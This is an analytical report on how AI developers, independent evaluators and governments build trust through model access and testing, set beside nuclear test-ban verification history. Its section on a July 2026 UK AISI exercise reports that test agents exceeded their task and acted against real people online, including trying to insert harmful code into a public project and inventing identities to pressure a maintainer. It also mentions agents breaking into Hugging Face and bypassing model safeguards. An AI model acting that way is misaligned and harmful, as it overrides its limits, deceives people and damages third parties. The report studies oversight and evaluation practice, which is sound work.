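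Anthropic announced its terms on 15 October. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reported that it gave six METR staff company laptops, office space and tools broadly comparable to those of its own risk team. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* adds that an information barrier hides their work even from METR colleagues on other Anthropic projects. Anthropic also requires evaluators with this access to own no shares in the company and not to depend on it financially. It reserved this level of access for METR and created two lower tiers for others, which UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* describes.

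OpenAI signed with four organisations on 16 November. Their terms differ from one another, as Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* sets out.

| Evaluator | What it may see | What it may publish |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Most internal systems, but not customer data, confidential legal advice or some details of model architecture | Its own assessments, which Anthropic can't veto but can redact in narrow categories |
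| SecureBio at Anthropic | Enough for narrow reviews | Results that Anthropic has approved |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Selected models, training records and pre-approved staff, for four months | Two reports, with redactions of confidential information if OpenAI asks |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Selected models and OpenAI's own alignment tests, for six weeks | Nothing about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
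| Goodfire at OpenAI | The inner workings of models in training | Some lessons, although OpenAI's researchers are the main audience |

METR also has an agreement with OpenAI to look for misbehaviour in the company's largest training run of one kind. METR can set its own priorities within that run, but it had proposed a much broader survey.

Anthropic's terms with METR are the strongest in the table. If METR thinks a redaction is excessive, it can say so publicly without revealing the contents. Apollo has some of the same protection, since OpenAI can't ask for a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable. But Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may disclose the refusal. The confirmation rule guards against rumour, but it also makes it harder to report what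 employees know and never wrote down.

Several researchers thought OpenAI had promised more. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that no assessor could read the company's internal messages and that only two of the four assessors seemed free to talk to employees. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI also often approves the members of the assessors' teams. (The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI.) OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such assessments, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to people not on the approved list.

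Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of evaluators and notes that OpenAI was not forced to admit them, but finds that none of them will check whether the company follows its own safety practices. This is a serious gap for a government deciding whether to trust the developer. Mowshowitz also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire refused. An evaluator that has received such an offer, or might receive one, may find it harder to seem independent.

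Even full access is of limited use to a team too small to read everything. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs, quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, argues that six people cannot audit a frontier laboratory and will spend most of their time keeping up with its documents. The outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack had this problem. Mother Jones reported that three researchers had six days on site and handed much of the analysis to AI agents whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human's.

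### When developers test each other

Developers can also test each other's models without a third party. In summer 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their internal safety tests on the other's public models. Each company relaxed some safeguards that would have interfered with the tests. Both published the results on 27 August, and OpenAI called the exercise the first of its kind.

Anthropic found OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini models at least as well aligned as its own, but saw worrying behaviour in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, particularly over misuse. OpenAI found that Anthropic's Claude 4 models were good at deciding which instructions should take priority but weaker against jailbreaks, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other's AI Models*. Each company had a commercial reason to find fault with the other, so Anthropic's praise for o3 is more believable than the same praise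 from an ally of OpenAI. But each also knew that its competitor was about to publish, which may have discouraged unfair criticism and some fair criticism too.

OpenAI and Anthropic published their safety evaluations of each other's models despite a dispute. Mezha's *OpenAI та Anthropic провели взаємну оцінку безпеки своїх моделей ШІ* notes that earlier that month Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's access to its tools over a suspected breach of its terms of use. This is only modest evidence that testing can survive a dispute, because most of the work was probably finished by then. Little was at stake either, since the models were already public and both companies had released newer ones before the results came out.

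### What legal power adds

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, so access in the EU no longer depends entirely on developers' consent. Article 92 lets the Commission's AI Office evaluate a model to investigate large-scale risks, or to check compliance when the developer's documents are not enough. The Commission can demand access to the model, including its source code, and can appoint independent experts. A developer that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

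A tester with this power has less reason to be lenient, because the developer can't punish it by withholding the next model. This gives other governments more reason to believe its findings. Legal power can therefore support trust in the tester while removing the need to trust the developer to grant access. But the Act does not apply to research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, so it is doubtful that the Commission could use Article 92 to demand access to a model before launch, when testing is most useful.

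An order is also a poor way to get the kind of help OpenAI gave UK AISI in 2025, when it built special configurations in response to the institute's latest results. A regulator can demand the source code, but it can hardly demand that an engineer volunteer where the safeguards are weakest, and Thurnherr notes that an institute may not know what to ask for. Anthropic compares METR's team to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks, though it admits the parallel is imperfect. Bank examiners have legal authority, and a bank that deceives them can expect a penalty, whereas METR is there by invitation. Because Anthropic's candour is voluntary, it is better evidence of the company's character than a bank's candour is, but the public can count on the bank examiner still being there next year.

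Compulsion in one jurisdiction may also make developers more guarded in others. The AI Office represents the EU in the Network and regulates the same companies that other members test by agreement. If UK AISI or CAISI shares a developer's private results with the whole Network, those results reach a regulator that can fine the developer. A developer's lawyers would have good reason to ask for a promise against such sharing before the company gives testers access.

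## How trust held up when access was blocked and a test went wrong in 2026

UK AISI can test an unreleased model only if the developer agrees, and in 2026 it became clear that the developer's government can also limit access. Most of the leading developers are American, and the US government twice restricted foreign access to their models that year. That summer, agents that UK AISI was testing acted against real people. Each of these events gave someone a reason to stop cooperating, so they are a better test of trust than years in which nothing went wrong.

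### The June cut-off

The relationship looked strong in spring 2026. When Anthropic announced its Mythos model in April, UK AISI was the only government body outside the United States to receive it for safety testing. The institute released its findings six days later, according to *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, a New York Times article carried in The Indian Express.

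On 12 June the US government issued an export-control directive that barred all foreign nationals, including those living in the US, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, then Anthropic's most capable models. Anthropic complied by disabling both models for all customers, according to the *Open Letter Opposing the Suspension of Australian and US Allies Access* (2026), which urged Australia's government to act. Anthropic said the security concern behind the directive did not justify it, and more than 100 cybersecurity experts and executives asked the US government to lift the directive, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Cybersecurity Execs Urge the Trump Administration to Ease Restrictions* (2026).

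The dispute began when US authorities acted after discovering a way round the models' safeguards, according to a Financial Times report relayed in Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*. But experts disagreed about what this test result meant. In iTnews' *Security leaders say lift export controls for Anthropic's Mythos-class models*, the security researcher Katie Moussouris points out that the researchers got round the safeguards with defensive requests, such as asking a model to fix faulty code. She argues that nobody could remove this ability without making the models worse at repairing software. So even an accurate result can damage trust between governments if one acts alone on its own interpretation.

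The directive seems to have interrupted UK AISI's own testing only briefly, if at all. A British minister told the House of Lords on 16 June that the institute had been one of only a handful of organisations with access to Mythos and Fable before release, as Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records. By late July the institute was running Mythos 5 with some safeguards off.

But in August the Financial Times reported that the British Cabinet Office, which coordinates the work of government, had ordered an urgent assessment of the risks of losing access to the newest models. When a government tries to make itself less vulnerable to a supplier's failure, that suggests it trusts the supplier less.

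### A model for American organisations only

Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September and gave it only to approved American organisations. This was the first time UK AISI had no part in testing an Anthropic model before release, according to IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*.

The decision to withhold the model at first appeared to be Anthropic's own. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reported on 9 September that the company had declined to submit it. The Financial Times reported that some UK government officials suspected the US government had asked Anthropic to decline, but they had no confirmation. Anthropic's announcement had said it was coordinating with the US government to give more partners access, in the US and abroad.

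UK AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, wrote to a parliamentary committee that month. The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us* reports that, according to the letter, Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the United States had the model, and the institute was "in daily conversation" with companies including Anthropic. De Zoete added that the institute's "trusted relationships" let it test a range of important models, and that it had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release, according to Mint. The letter is good evidence that contact continued but weaker evidence of trust, because a director who depends on developers' goodwill would probably write much the same even if he felt let down.

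On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from UK AISI until the US government had tested them. A senior American official said the government wanted to make sure US systems were secure before partners received the models (Stan, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, 2026). A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard. The day before Politico's report, Britain's foreign secretary had told the UN Security Council that the institute worked "hand in glove with the United States" (Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office, *Foreign Secretary Address to the UNSC on Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

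The request gave American testers first access but did not rule out British tests. The official also said this had been American policy with every new frontier model. If so, earlier American reviews must have finished in time for UK AISI to test before release, and the September reviews may have taken longer. Under such a rule, British testers can start only when CAISI, a much smaller body than UK AISI, has finished. If a developer launches a model as soon as the American review ends, the British lose the chance to find flaws before release. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, took the request to cover Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which the two companies had launched on 22 September.

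If Anthropic was following the White House's wishes, UK AISI could learn little about the company from its refusal. A developer that valued the institute and one that was glad to avoid it would both have found it hard to say no to the White House, particularly after the June directive. OpenAI's willingness to share GPT-6 Astra may be no more informative, because the White House may not yet have made its request or may already have finished reviewing that model.

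### Why access came back

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had changed its mind and that developers could again give UK AISI early access (The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models*, 2026). *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) puts the interruption at 17 days, the time between the two newspaper reports. But 40 days before the reversal, Anthropic had launched Mythos 5.1 without British testing.

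The next day Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that UK AISI was evaluating the latest models, "including Gemini 4 Argon". This is weak evidence that access had been restored, because Gemini is Google's model and Politico had named only OpenAI and Anthropic as the companies the White House had asked. The institute's *Updates on AISI's work* shows that it had signed a research memorandum with Google DeepMind in December 2025, so it may never have lost access to Google's models. Narayan did not list all the models under test, and ministers never confirmed a wider loss of access, according to a Reuters report carried by The Indian Express.

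The simplest reading is that a home government can override any trust between a developer and a foreign tester. If Washington was behind the Mythos 5.1 decision, that explains how Anthropic could talk to the institute every day and still withhold the model. The reversal also fits this reading, since the companies could share models again only when Washington allowed it. Cavanaugh and Camilleri conclude that UK AISI can no longer take its privileged access for granted, and note that only legislation could let it compel companies to share models. Even a British law might not have helped in September, because Anthropic would still have been under pressure from Washington and would have faced conflicting demands from two governments.

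Three years of useful results from the British institute may have helped to restore access, though the accounts of the reversal do not mention them as a reason for it. American officials had some reason to value the British testers, who had worked with CAISI in July to assess the hacking ability of Kimi K3, a Chinese model. It would also have been harder for British ministers to argue for an institute that had found nothing.

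Press reports point to diplomacy as the reason the White House restored UK access to new AI models for safety tests. The Telegraph credited Narayan's lobbying, according to LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests*. Narayan credited a gathering of AI developers that King Charles III hosted in Scotland, according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*. The prime minister, Andy Burnham, had also met Trump in New York on 22 September and wanted Britain to act as an "honest broker" on global AI standards.

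American policy may have been softening anyway. In the week of Politico's report, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI model had gained unauthorised access to files on a government website. On 9 October Trump's AI task force said developers must report security incidents. An administration starting to take such incidents more seriously might have welcomed a second group of testers regardless of who lobbied for them.

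On this evidence, American policy probably led to the block, and diplomacy did more to reverse it than the institute's test results did. The results may still have helped indirectly by making the institute worth lobbying for.

A comparison with Australia could help separate these explanations. Australia belongs to the same intelligence alliance as Britain and the United States, but in May it was still setting up its testing institute. If the United States also agreed in October to let Australia test unreleased models, the change was general and Britain's record explains little. If it made an exception for Britain alone, both Britain's record and the lobbying become more plausible explanations.

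American records would show whether the officials who argued for the reversal cited British findings. It would also help to know what OpenAI and Anthropic told the White House. If a company used up political favours to get a foreign tester back, that would be stronger evidence of trust than merely waiting for permission. If Anthropic gave UK AISI its next model as soon as Washington allowed it, the White House was probably the only obstacle.

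The British government had its access back but was still trying to depend less on the United States. Asked whether the arrangement would last, Narayan said that a country "reliant on someone else's technology" had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". He also planned to argue that Britain should develop more of its own technology.

### The accident in July

By the time Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1, UK AISI had given developers a reason to be wary of the institute itself. In late July it ran a hacking exercise 122 times, using seven models. In ten of those runs, agents went beyond their task and acted on the live internet against real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get harmful code into a public software project and invented several identities to pressure the person who had to approve it. That person refused. UK AISI's *Incident Report*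 counts 19 such actions between 25 and 28 July, and the institute's investigation found no resulting harm.

UK AISI had given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking to measure the models' full ability. It admitted that it had set up some runs so badly that the agents wrongly believed they had to go beyond the task to solve it. It also admitted that it had not told the agents to leave real people alone, because earlier models had not seemed to need the instruction, and that it had no monitoring designed to watch the exercise as it ran. Staff stopped every run within an hour of the first alert, but by then the behaviour had been going on for up to three days.

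Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. The actions occurred in 9 of 43 Mythos 5 runs and 1 of 35 GPT-5.6 Sol runs. Later agents found and reused material that an earlier one had left behind, so the runs were not independent, and most of the actions belonged to a single line of activity. The figures therefore do not establish that Mythos 5 is seven times as likely to misbehave.

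The institute published its account in early August, after notifying GitHub, where the agents had been active. It also contacted other affected parties, paused its highest-risk cyber tests and planned an independent review by METR.

About two months later, on 1 October, the AI Security Institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) announced that the institute could resume most of its evaluations. It had made three changes, with support from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre:

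- tighter controls on internet access, which staff now have to justify instead of allowing by default
- monitoring that can flag or block an agent's actions during a test
- a review of how it designs evaluations, on the assumption that a capable model may try to exceed its task

The institute called this the first phase of the work. On 23 October it published a further study of why Mythos 5 behaved as it did.

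### Whether disclosure protected the institute

Developers trust a testing institute to report its findings truthfully and to keep dangerous models under control. UK AISI gave developers evidence of its honesty by publishing its account, which also contained evidence that it had been careless.

UK AISI's disclosure of the accident is limited evidence of its honesty, because it could hardly count on keeping the accident secret. The agents had acted in public, and at least one person outside the institute had become suspicious of the code. The institute's admissions about its own decisions are more persuasive, because outsiders could not easily have discovered them. For example, it acknowledged that it had been too slow to reconsider the risks of internet access as models improved.

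The institute also described the agents' conduct as "precisely the kind of behaviour AISI exists to uncover", which is true but makes an accident sound like a planned discovery. Some press coverage was similar. Eastern Eye's *UK AI Security Institute Exposes the Most Dangerous Behaviours* treated the episode mainly as a success for the testers, and Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* focused on the model's deceptive behaviour.

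Others were less impressed. Willison (2026), an independent software developer, wrote that the institute had "accidentally attacked other companies". According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, some commentators wondered whether this and similar incidents were a stunt to show how powerful the developers' models were. That suspicion is a problem for any tester that works closely with companies, because an alarming result can also advertise their models.

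OpenAI's public reaction was mild. It said the test conditions did not reflect ordinary use and that it would keep working with evaluators on testing safely, according to eSecurity Planet's *UK AI tests found 19 unauthorized agent actions*. OpenAI was poorly placed to complain, because its own agents had broken into Hugging Face that month. Anthropic had also reported incidents of its own. A company with a clean record might have criticized the institute more harshly.

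The developers' later actions are better evidence of trust than their statements. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, about a month after UK AISI disclosed the accident and while the institute's riskiest cyber tests were still on hold. UK AISI had access to the model before its release, so the accident did not end OpenAI's cooperation.

Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 from every organisation outside the United States, including those that had had no accident, so American policy is a better explanation for the decision than the accident in the British test. The accident could still have been one reason, because Mythos 5 had caused most of the trouble in that test only weeks earlier. It may also have made it easier for American officials to argue that they should test new models first, though the official whom Politico quoted did not mention it.

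In Britain, UK AISI's political standing seems to have survived. When the chair of the House of Commons science committee wrote to Narayan on 4 September to ask about AI safety, she raised the Hugging Face attack but not the institute's accident (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). Three days later the chair of the business committee wrote to the institute to complain, but about how long his members had waited for a meeting (Byrne, *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, 2026). Later that month Burnham told world leaders that the institute should play a leading role in AI safety.

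Disclosure probably helped, but it is hard to know how much. The institute was also lucky, since by its own account only human vigilance had prevented a worse outcome in several cases. If the harmful code had got through and damaged a company's systems, an equally frank report might not have been enough to preserve trust.

### The five signs before and after

The table compares UK AISI's position before these events with its position in September and October, using the five observable signs of trust.

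| Sign | Before | September and October |
|---|---|---|
| Depth of access | Anthropic and OpenAI let the institute switch off safeguards | Little public evidence either way |
| How early access came | Before release for Mythos and Fable | Before release for GPT-6 Astra, but not for Mythos 5.1 |
| Publishing adverse findings | The institute reported weaknesses in leading models | It published unfavourable findings about GPT-6 Astra and Mythos 5 |
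| Accepting another's results | Britain and the United States tested Kimi K3 together | The United States wanted its own review first, and Britain still wanted the models |
| Surviving a dispute | Few serious disputes to survive | Contact continued, and Washington reportedly dropped its request |

The clearest change was in the timing of access, and the cause was probably American policy more than any developer's doubts about the institute.

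UK AISI remained willing to publish bad news. On 28 September, four days after Politico's report, it published a finding that, in simulations, GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks on software supply chains more often than OpenAI's earlier models. An institute worried about its access could easily have delayed publication. This finding was about one company's latest product, whereas the jailbreaks UK AISI reported in 2024 had worked on many companies' models.

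Neither government seems to have treated the other's tests as a substitute for its own. Britain lobbied for access to the models, when it could have left the first review to CAISI and asked only for the findings. It may have had good reasons besides doubts about CAISI's work, such as wanting to check British systems against the newest hacking tools. But although the two countries have tested models together since 2024, each still wanted to do its own tests when access became scarce.

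Continued cooperation by both sides is limited evidence of trust. UK AISI had few alternatives, because it cannot study the most capable models without the companies that make them. OpenAI could have relied on CAISI and private evaluators instead, so its decision to supply GPT-6 Astra after the accident is better evidence of trust than the institute's continued requests for models. Anthropic had the same choice, but Narayan's October announcement named none of its models, so it is unclear whether the company had resumed sharing them before release.

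## What joint technical experiments did for nuclear arms control

Joint AI testing is about two years old and has mostly involved allies. Nuclear arms control has a much longer record of technical cooperation between rivals, whose experts met as early as 1958 to study how to detect bomb tests. In 1988 Soviet and American teams measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites, and two years later a disputed treaty entered into force. But relations between the two governments were improving quickly at the time, so the experiments may deserve less credit than the timing suggests.

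### Twenty years of sharing seismic data

Seismometers can detect an underground nuclear explosion from thousands of kilometres away. To police a worldwide test ban, governments would need to pool seismic records from many countries. In July 1976, after a Swedish proposal, the disarmament conference in Geneva set up the Group of Scientific Experts to work out how to do this. The group continued for twenty years.

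The Group of Scientific Experts wanted to know whether stations in many countries could send comparable seismic data to common centres in time to be useful. In its 1984 trial, as Console describes in *The GSE Story*, stations mainly exchanged "Level I" data, basic measurements such as each seismic wave's arrival time and strength. The group told the Conference on Disarmament that this was its first trial to make regular use of the World Meteorological Organization's telecommunications network. In 1986 the Soviet Union proposed exchanging Level II data, the full recordings, which would let other countries check how a station's staff had read the signal. The group reported on a second trial in 1992 and began running a third at full scale in January 1995.

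Negotiators built this work into the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996. They also used the seismic network as the model for the treaty's three other networks, which detect underwater sound, very low-pitched sound in the air and radioactive material. The whole system has about 300 stations, according to NORSAR (2025), the Norwegian institute that runs six of them. According to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Testing and Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty (CTBT) Timeline*, 178 states have ratified the treaty, but it is not in force because eight states whose ratification it requires, including the United States, have not ratified it. The treaty's organisation therefore runs the network provisionally (CTBTO, 2025).

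Politics explains the timing of the treaty better than the trials do. Negotiations began only in 1994, after the Cold War had ended and more than 17 years after the group started work. Good data had not persuaded governments to negotiate, but it meant they had a tested system ready once they wanted one. The group's long mandates also kept its members in contact for years, so any trust among them may have come as much from familiarity as from the data.

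The Network's joint testing exercises are more like these trials than like arms inspections, since both the exercises and the trials deal with methods and have low stakes. If the parallel holds, the exercises could make it easier for governments to act on shared AI results without making them more willing to.

### American seismometers in Kazakhstan

On 28 May 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group, agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to set up three seismic stations around each country's main nuclear test site. The project aimed to show that verification was no obstacle to a halt in testing, according to NRDC's *Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project Status Report* (1986). Six weeks later, researchers from three American universities set up the first station in Kazakhstan, according to *A New U.S.-U.S.S.R. Seismological Program* (Berger,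 Brune and colleagues, 1987). NRDC expected the permanent instruments, in boreholes 300 feet deep, to detect explosions on the test site as small as a few tons, when the legal limit was 150,000 tons.

The Soviet Union had stopped testing in August 1985, so the stations had no Soviet nuclear explosions to record. The Los Angeles Times (1986) reported that Moscow had not decided whether the Americans could keep recording if tests resumed. Thomas Cochran, the NRDC scientist who thought of the project, suggested that the Soviets might not want precise measurements of their bombs. Admitting foreign instruments was still a striking step for a secretive government, but doing so during a series of weapons tests would have been riskier and therefore a stronger signal.

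Soviet testing resumed in February 1987, and that June the two organisations agreed to move the stations. In September, American and Soviet scientists jointly set off three large chemical explosions to find out how sensitive the instruments were.

The American side of the bargain went less well. The Reagan administration would let Soviet seismologists visit the proposed station sites around Nevada only if they agreed to watch a nuclear test and a demonstration of its preferred measuring method. The seismologists had not accepted these terms, so NRDC prepared to choose the sites without their visit.

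NRDC believed that moderate members of Congress had seen the project as a sign that Soviet attitudes to verification were changing. On 8 August 1986 the House of Representatives voted to stop funding all but the smallest nuclear tests for a year, though Congress dropped the measure before it became law. NRDC had an interest in claiming some influence over that vote, and the growth of the station network is firmer evidence of the project's effect. In April 1988 a consortium of American universities and the US Geological Survey began a joint programme with the Soviet Academy. By 1993 the programme had stations across the former Soviet Union, and a similar number in the United States sent data to Russia.

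Amramina and Pilipenko, the Russian historians of the project, conclude that non-governmental organisations can achieve what politicians cannot. The organisation behind this project moved faster than the American government, but it needed Soviet permission, and the Soviet leadership already wanted a test ban. Mikhail Gorbachev, who had come to power in 1985, stood to gain from showing Americans that his country would accept monitoring. The monitoring stations may have been more a result of the new Soviet policy than a cause of it.

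### The quarrel over 150 kilotons

In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which banned underground weapons tests above 150 kilotons, about ten times the size of the Hiroshima bomb. The United States had not ratified it by 1976, but both countries agreed that year to observe the limit. American officials later suspected that the Soviets were exceeding it, which led to a dispute between the two governments.

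To estimate the size of a distant explosion, seismologists first measured the magnitude of its waves and then converted this into a yield, the energy released. The conversion had the form

M = A + B log q + correction

where M is the magnitude, q is the yield in kilotons, and A and B come from earlier explosions of known size. The Americans had taken their figures from tests in Nevada and French tests in the Sahara. Both places have hot rock deep underground, which weakens the waves. The rock under the Soviet site in Kazakhstan weakens them much less, so a Soviet bomb looked bigger than a Nevada bomb of the same size. Seismologists knew that the error could be large. In 1965 the United States had set off an 80-kiloton explosion in Alaska, and the Nevada formula gave 300.

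In 1977 an American scientific panel agreed that readings of Soviet tests needed a correction, but it recommended only about half the amount the data suggested, to be fairly sure of never underestimating a test. According to *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993), this made tests near the 150-kiloton limit look like violations, and from 1981 the US government repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" cheating. Van der Vink and Paine found that with the best available correction, a few readings were still above the limit, but all were within the scatter expected from legal tests.

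Even with the right correction, a single estimate could be wrong by a factor of two. For a 150-kiloton explosion, 95% of estimates would fall between 75 and 300 kilotons. Defense Department witnesses told Congress that a test measured at 150 kilotons might therefore really have been 300. Van der Vink and Paine reply that a country planning a 300-kiloton test would have at most one chance in 40 of it measuring 150 or less, and the same chance of it measuring 600 or more, so it could not count on a low estimate.

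Seismologists could also reduce the scatter by using several kinds of wave. If each of Z independent methods has an uncertainty factor K, combining them gives

F = K^(1/√Z)

so a factor of 2 falls to about 1.6 with two methods and 1.5 with three. This only helps with random error. A mistaken correction for the rock shifts every reading from the site in the same direction, and taking more readings does nothing to remove it. For that, the Americans needed Soviet explosions whose yields they knew. The 1974 treaty had provided for an exchange of exactly this information, but only on ratification. The Americans therefore lacked the data that might have settled the doubts that were holding ratification up.

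### Two explosions in 1988

In December 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on the Joint Verification Experiment. Each would set off a nuclear explosion of 100 to 150 kilotons at its own test site and let the other measure it. The United States wanted to use the CORRTEX method, while the Soviet Union preferred seismic measurement. According to the Los Angeles Times article *U.S.-Soviet Pact Calls for Joint Blast Verification System Tests*, each could use the method it favoured.

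To use CORRTEX, technicians drill a second hole about ten metres from the bomb and lower an electrical cable into it. The shock wave crushes the cable from the bottom up, and the speed at which the cable shortens gives the yield. At a depth of 700 metres, misjudging the distance between the bomb and the cable by one metre changes the yield estimate by about 50 kilotons for an explosion near the limit. The Reagan administration expected the method to be accurate to within about 30% at Soviet sites. In a statement on the day of the Nevada test, President Reagan said he hoped the experiment would give the Soviets the information they needed to accept the routine use of CORRTEX (Reagan Library, 1988).

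On 17 August 1988 Soviet scientists watched the Nevada explosion. According to the Washington Post, CORRTEX measured it at 155 to 163 kilotons, which was over the limit. The Soviet news agency TASS reported that Soviet seismometers had measured 140 kilotons and that the Americans had therefore stayed within the limit. American officials agreed that the test was below the limit.

The two readings are compatible within their margins of error, since a method accurate to 30% could measure a 140-kiloton explosion as high as 182 kilotons. The published figures also came from newspapers, and one explosion cannot show which method is better. But the result undermined the claim that CORRTEX was clearly superior. In 1989 a Soviet journal printed the yields of many past tests. Four of these tests could be compared with records from a seismic station in Norway, and all four seismic readings were within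 30% of the published yields.

The Americans measured a Soviet explosion at Semipalatinsk on 14 September 1988. In *The Threshold Test Ban Treaty*, Ifft, deputy to the chief American negotiator in 1974, writes that both sides were satisfied and became more confident that they could verify the treaty. In its February 1990 report to Congress, the American government no longer alleged "likely" violations and referred only to what "past evidence suggested".

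The verification protocol of 1990 used both methods. It required notice of every test and allowed CORRTEX measurements above 50 kilotons, on-site inspections above 35 kilotons, and readings from three seismic stations in the testing country. The Senate approved ratification unanimously in September, and the treaty entered into force on 11 December 1990.

### How much Gorbachev explains

The political change came before the joint experiment. Nikita Khrushchev had resisted inspections on Soviet soil in the early 1960s, and Ifft attributes the new protocol's intrusive measures to Gorbachev's openness. Gorbachev had halted Soviet testing three years before the experiment, so the experiment can't have caused his change of policy.

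Van der Vink and Paine argue that verification was never the main obstacle to a complete test ban, because the Reagan and Bush administrations wanted to keep testing. CORRTEX needs a hole beside the bomb, so it cannot detect a secret test. A former Pentagon official wrote in 1988 that opponents of a complete ban in the US government liked this limitation, because time spent on the method delayed a ban. The official's account is more believable because he was arguing against a complete ban, while Paine worked for NRDC, which was campaigning for one. A Soviet foreign ministry official later told Paine that Moscow had gone along partly to avoid offending Washington during talks on other weapons.

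Better relations explain only part of what happened. Two friendly governments could have ratified the treaty with its original protocol, but they spent years on verification, tested both methods on real bombs and wrote both into a new protocol. The experiment probably shaped what they were willing to sign, and it gave the American government a respectable reason to drop an accusation that its own scientists had doubted. But the experiment would almost certainly not have taken place without Gorbachev.

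Participants remembered the personal contact more than the measurements. Viktor Mikhailov, who led the Soviet technical team in Nevada, thought the main result was the chance to talk to American nuclear physicists, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment*. Another Soviet participant, Evgeny Avrorin, said the two sides had developed "a level of trust in each other" and called the experiment key to their later collaborations. These favorable accounts come from people who kept working with the other side, and participants who came away suspicious had less reason to record their views.

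The two governments hardly used the procedures they had agreed on. Soviet teams monitored two American tests before Congress halted testing in 1992. American teams monitored no Soviet tests under the treaty, because the last Soviet test took place seven weeks before the treaty entered into force.

### Checking a bomb without seeing its design

A state can reveal the yield of a nuclear explosion fairly safely. Letting foreign inspectors watch it dismantle a warhead is harder, because an inspector who saw the weapon properly would learn how to build one. From 2007, Britain, which has nuclear weapons, and Norway, which doesn't, worked together on this problem. *The United Kingdom-Norway initiative* (Norway and the United Kingdom, 2010) describes the main exercise, held in Norway in June 2009.

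The two countries swapped roles. Norwegians played the nuclear power, "Torland", and the British played inspectors from "Luvania", a country without nuclear weapons. Torland was to dismantle one bomb, represented by a mock-up containing radioactive cobalt instead of plutonium. The inspectors first swept the rooms with radiation monitors and put seals on possible exits. They marked each seal with glitter set in glue, which formed a random pattern that was hard to reproduce, and later compared photographs of the pattern to check for tampering. At each stage they also checked the containers leaving the building.

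The inspectors used an information barrier to confirm what was in the sealed containers. A detector measured the gamma rays, and a computer compared them with the declared material, showed a green light for a match or a red one for a mismatch, and then deleted the data. Inspectors would have little reason to trust a device built by the other side, so the two countries designed it together, and each built a prototype. The inspectors used it four times and got a green light every time.

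Afterwards the inspectors reported high confidence that the declared objects had gone through the whole process, and the hosts were satisfied that they had revealed no secrets. There were still some obvious failures. Seals peeled off the painted walls, and the inspectors sometimes outnumbered their escorts and could have taken measurements unsupervised. None of their methods could show that the object was a real bomb to begin with, which specialists call the initialization problem. The participants also noticed that hosts and inspectors became friendlier as the work went on, and they suggested developing a way to measure trust.

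A second exercise, in Britain in December 2010, went less well. This time the British hosted, with instructions to put security first and to respond to requests rather than offer help. They withheld the building plans, would not discuss how the container was made, and described the building in terms that the Norwegian inspectors misunderstood. The inspectors left unsure how the operations they had discussed fitted into the dismantlement, and they could not rule out that the hosts might fool the detector. *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (Norway and the United Kingdom, 2015) concludes that helpful hosts had raised inspectors' confidence across the exercises, while ambiguous or inconsistent information had lowered it.

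The Federation of American Scientists' *Human Factors in Verifying Warhead Dismantlement* describes a separate British-American exercise in 2010 and 2011 in which the hosts expected an equal part in checking the equipment, but the monitors found the hosts' questions intrusive. When the monitors rebuffed them, the hosts began to doubt that the monitors sincerely wanted to cooperate.

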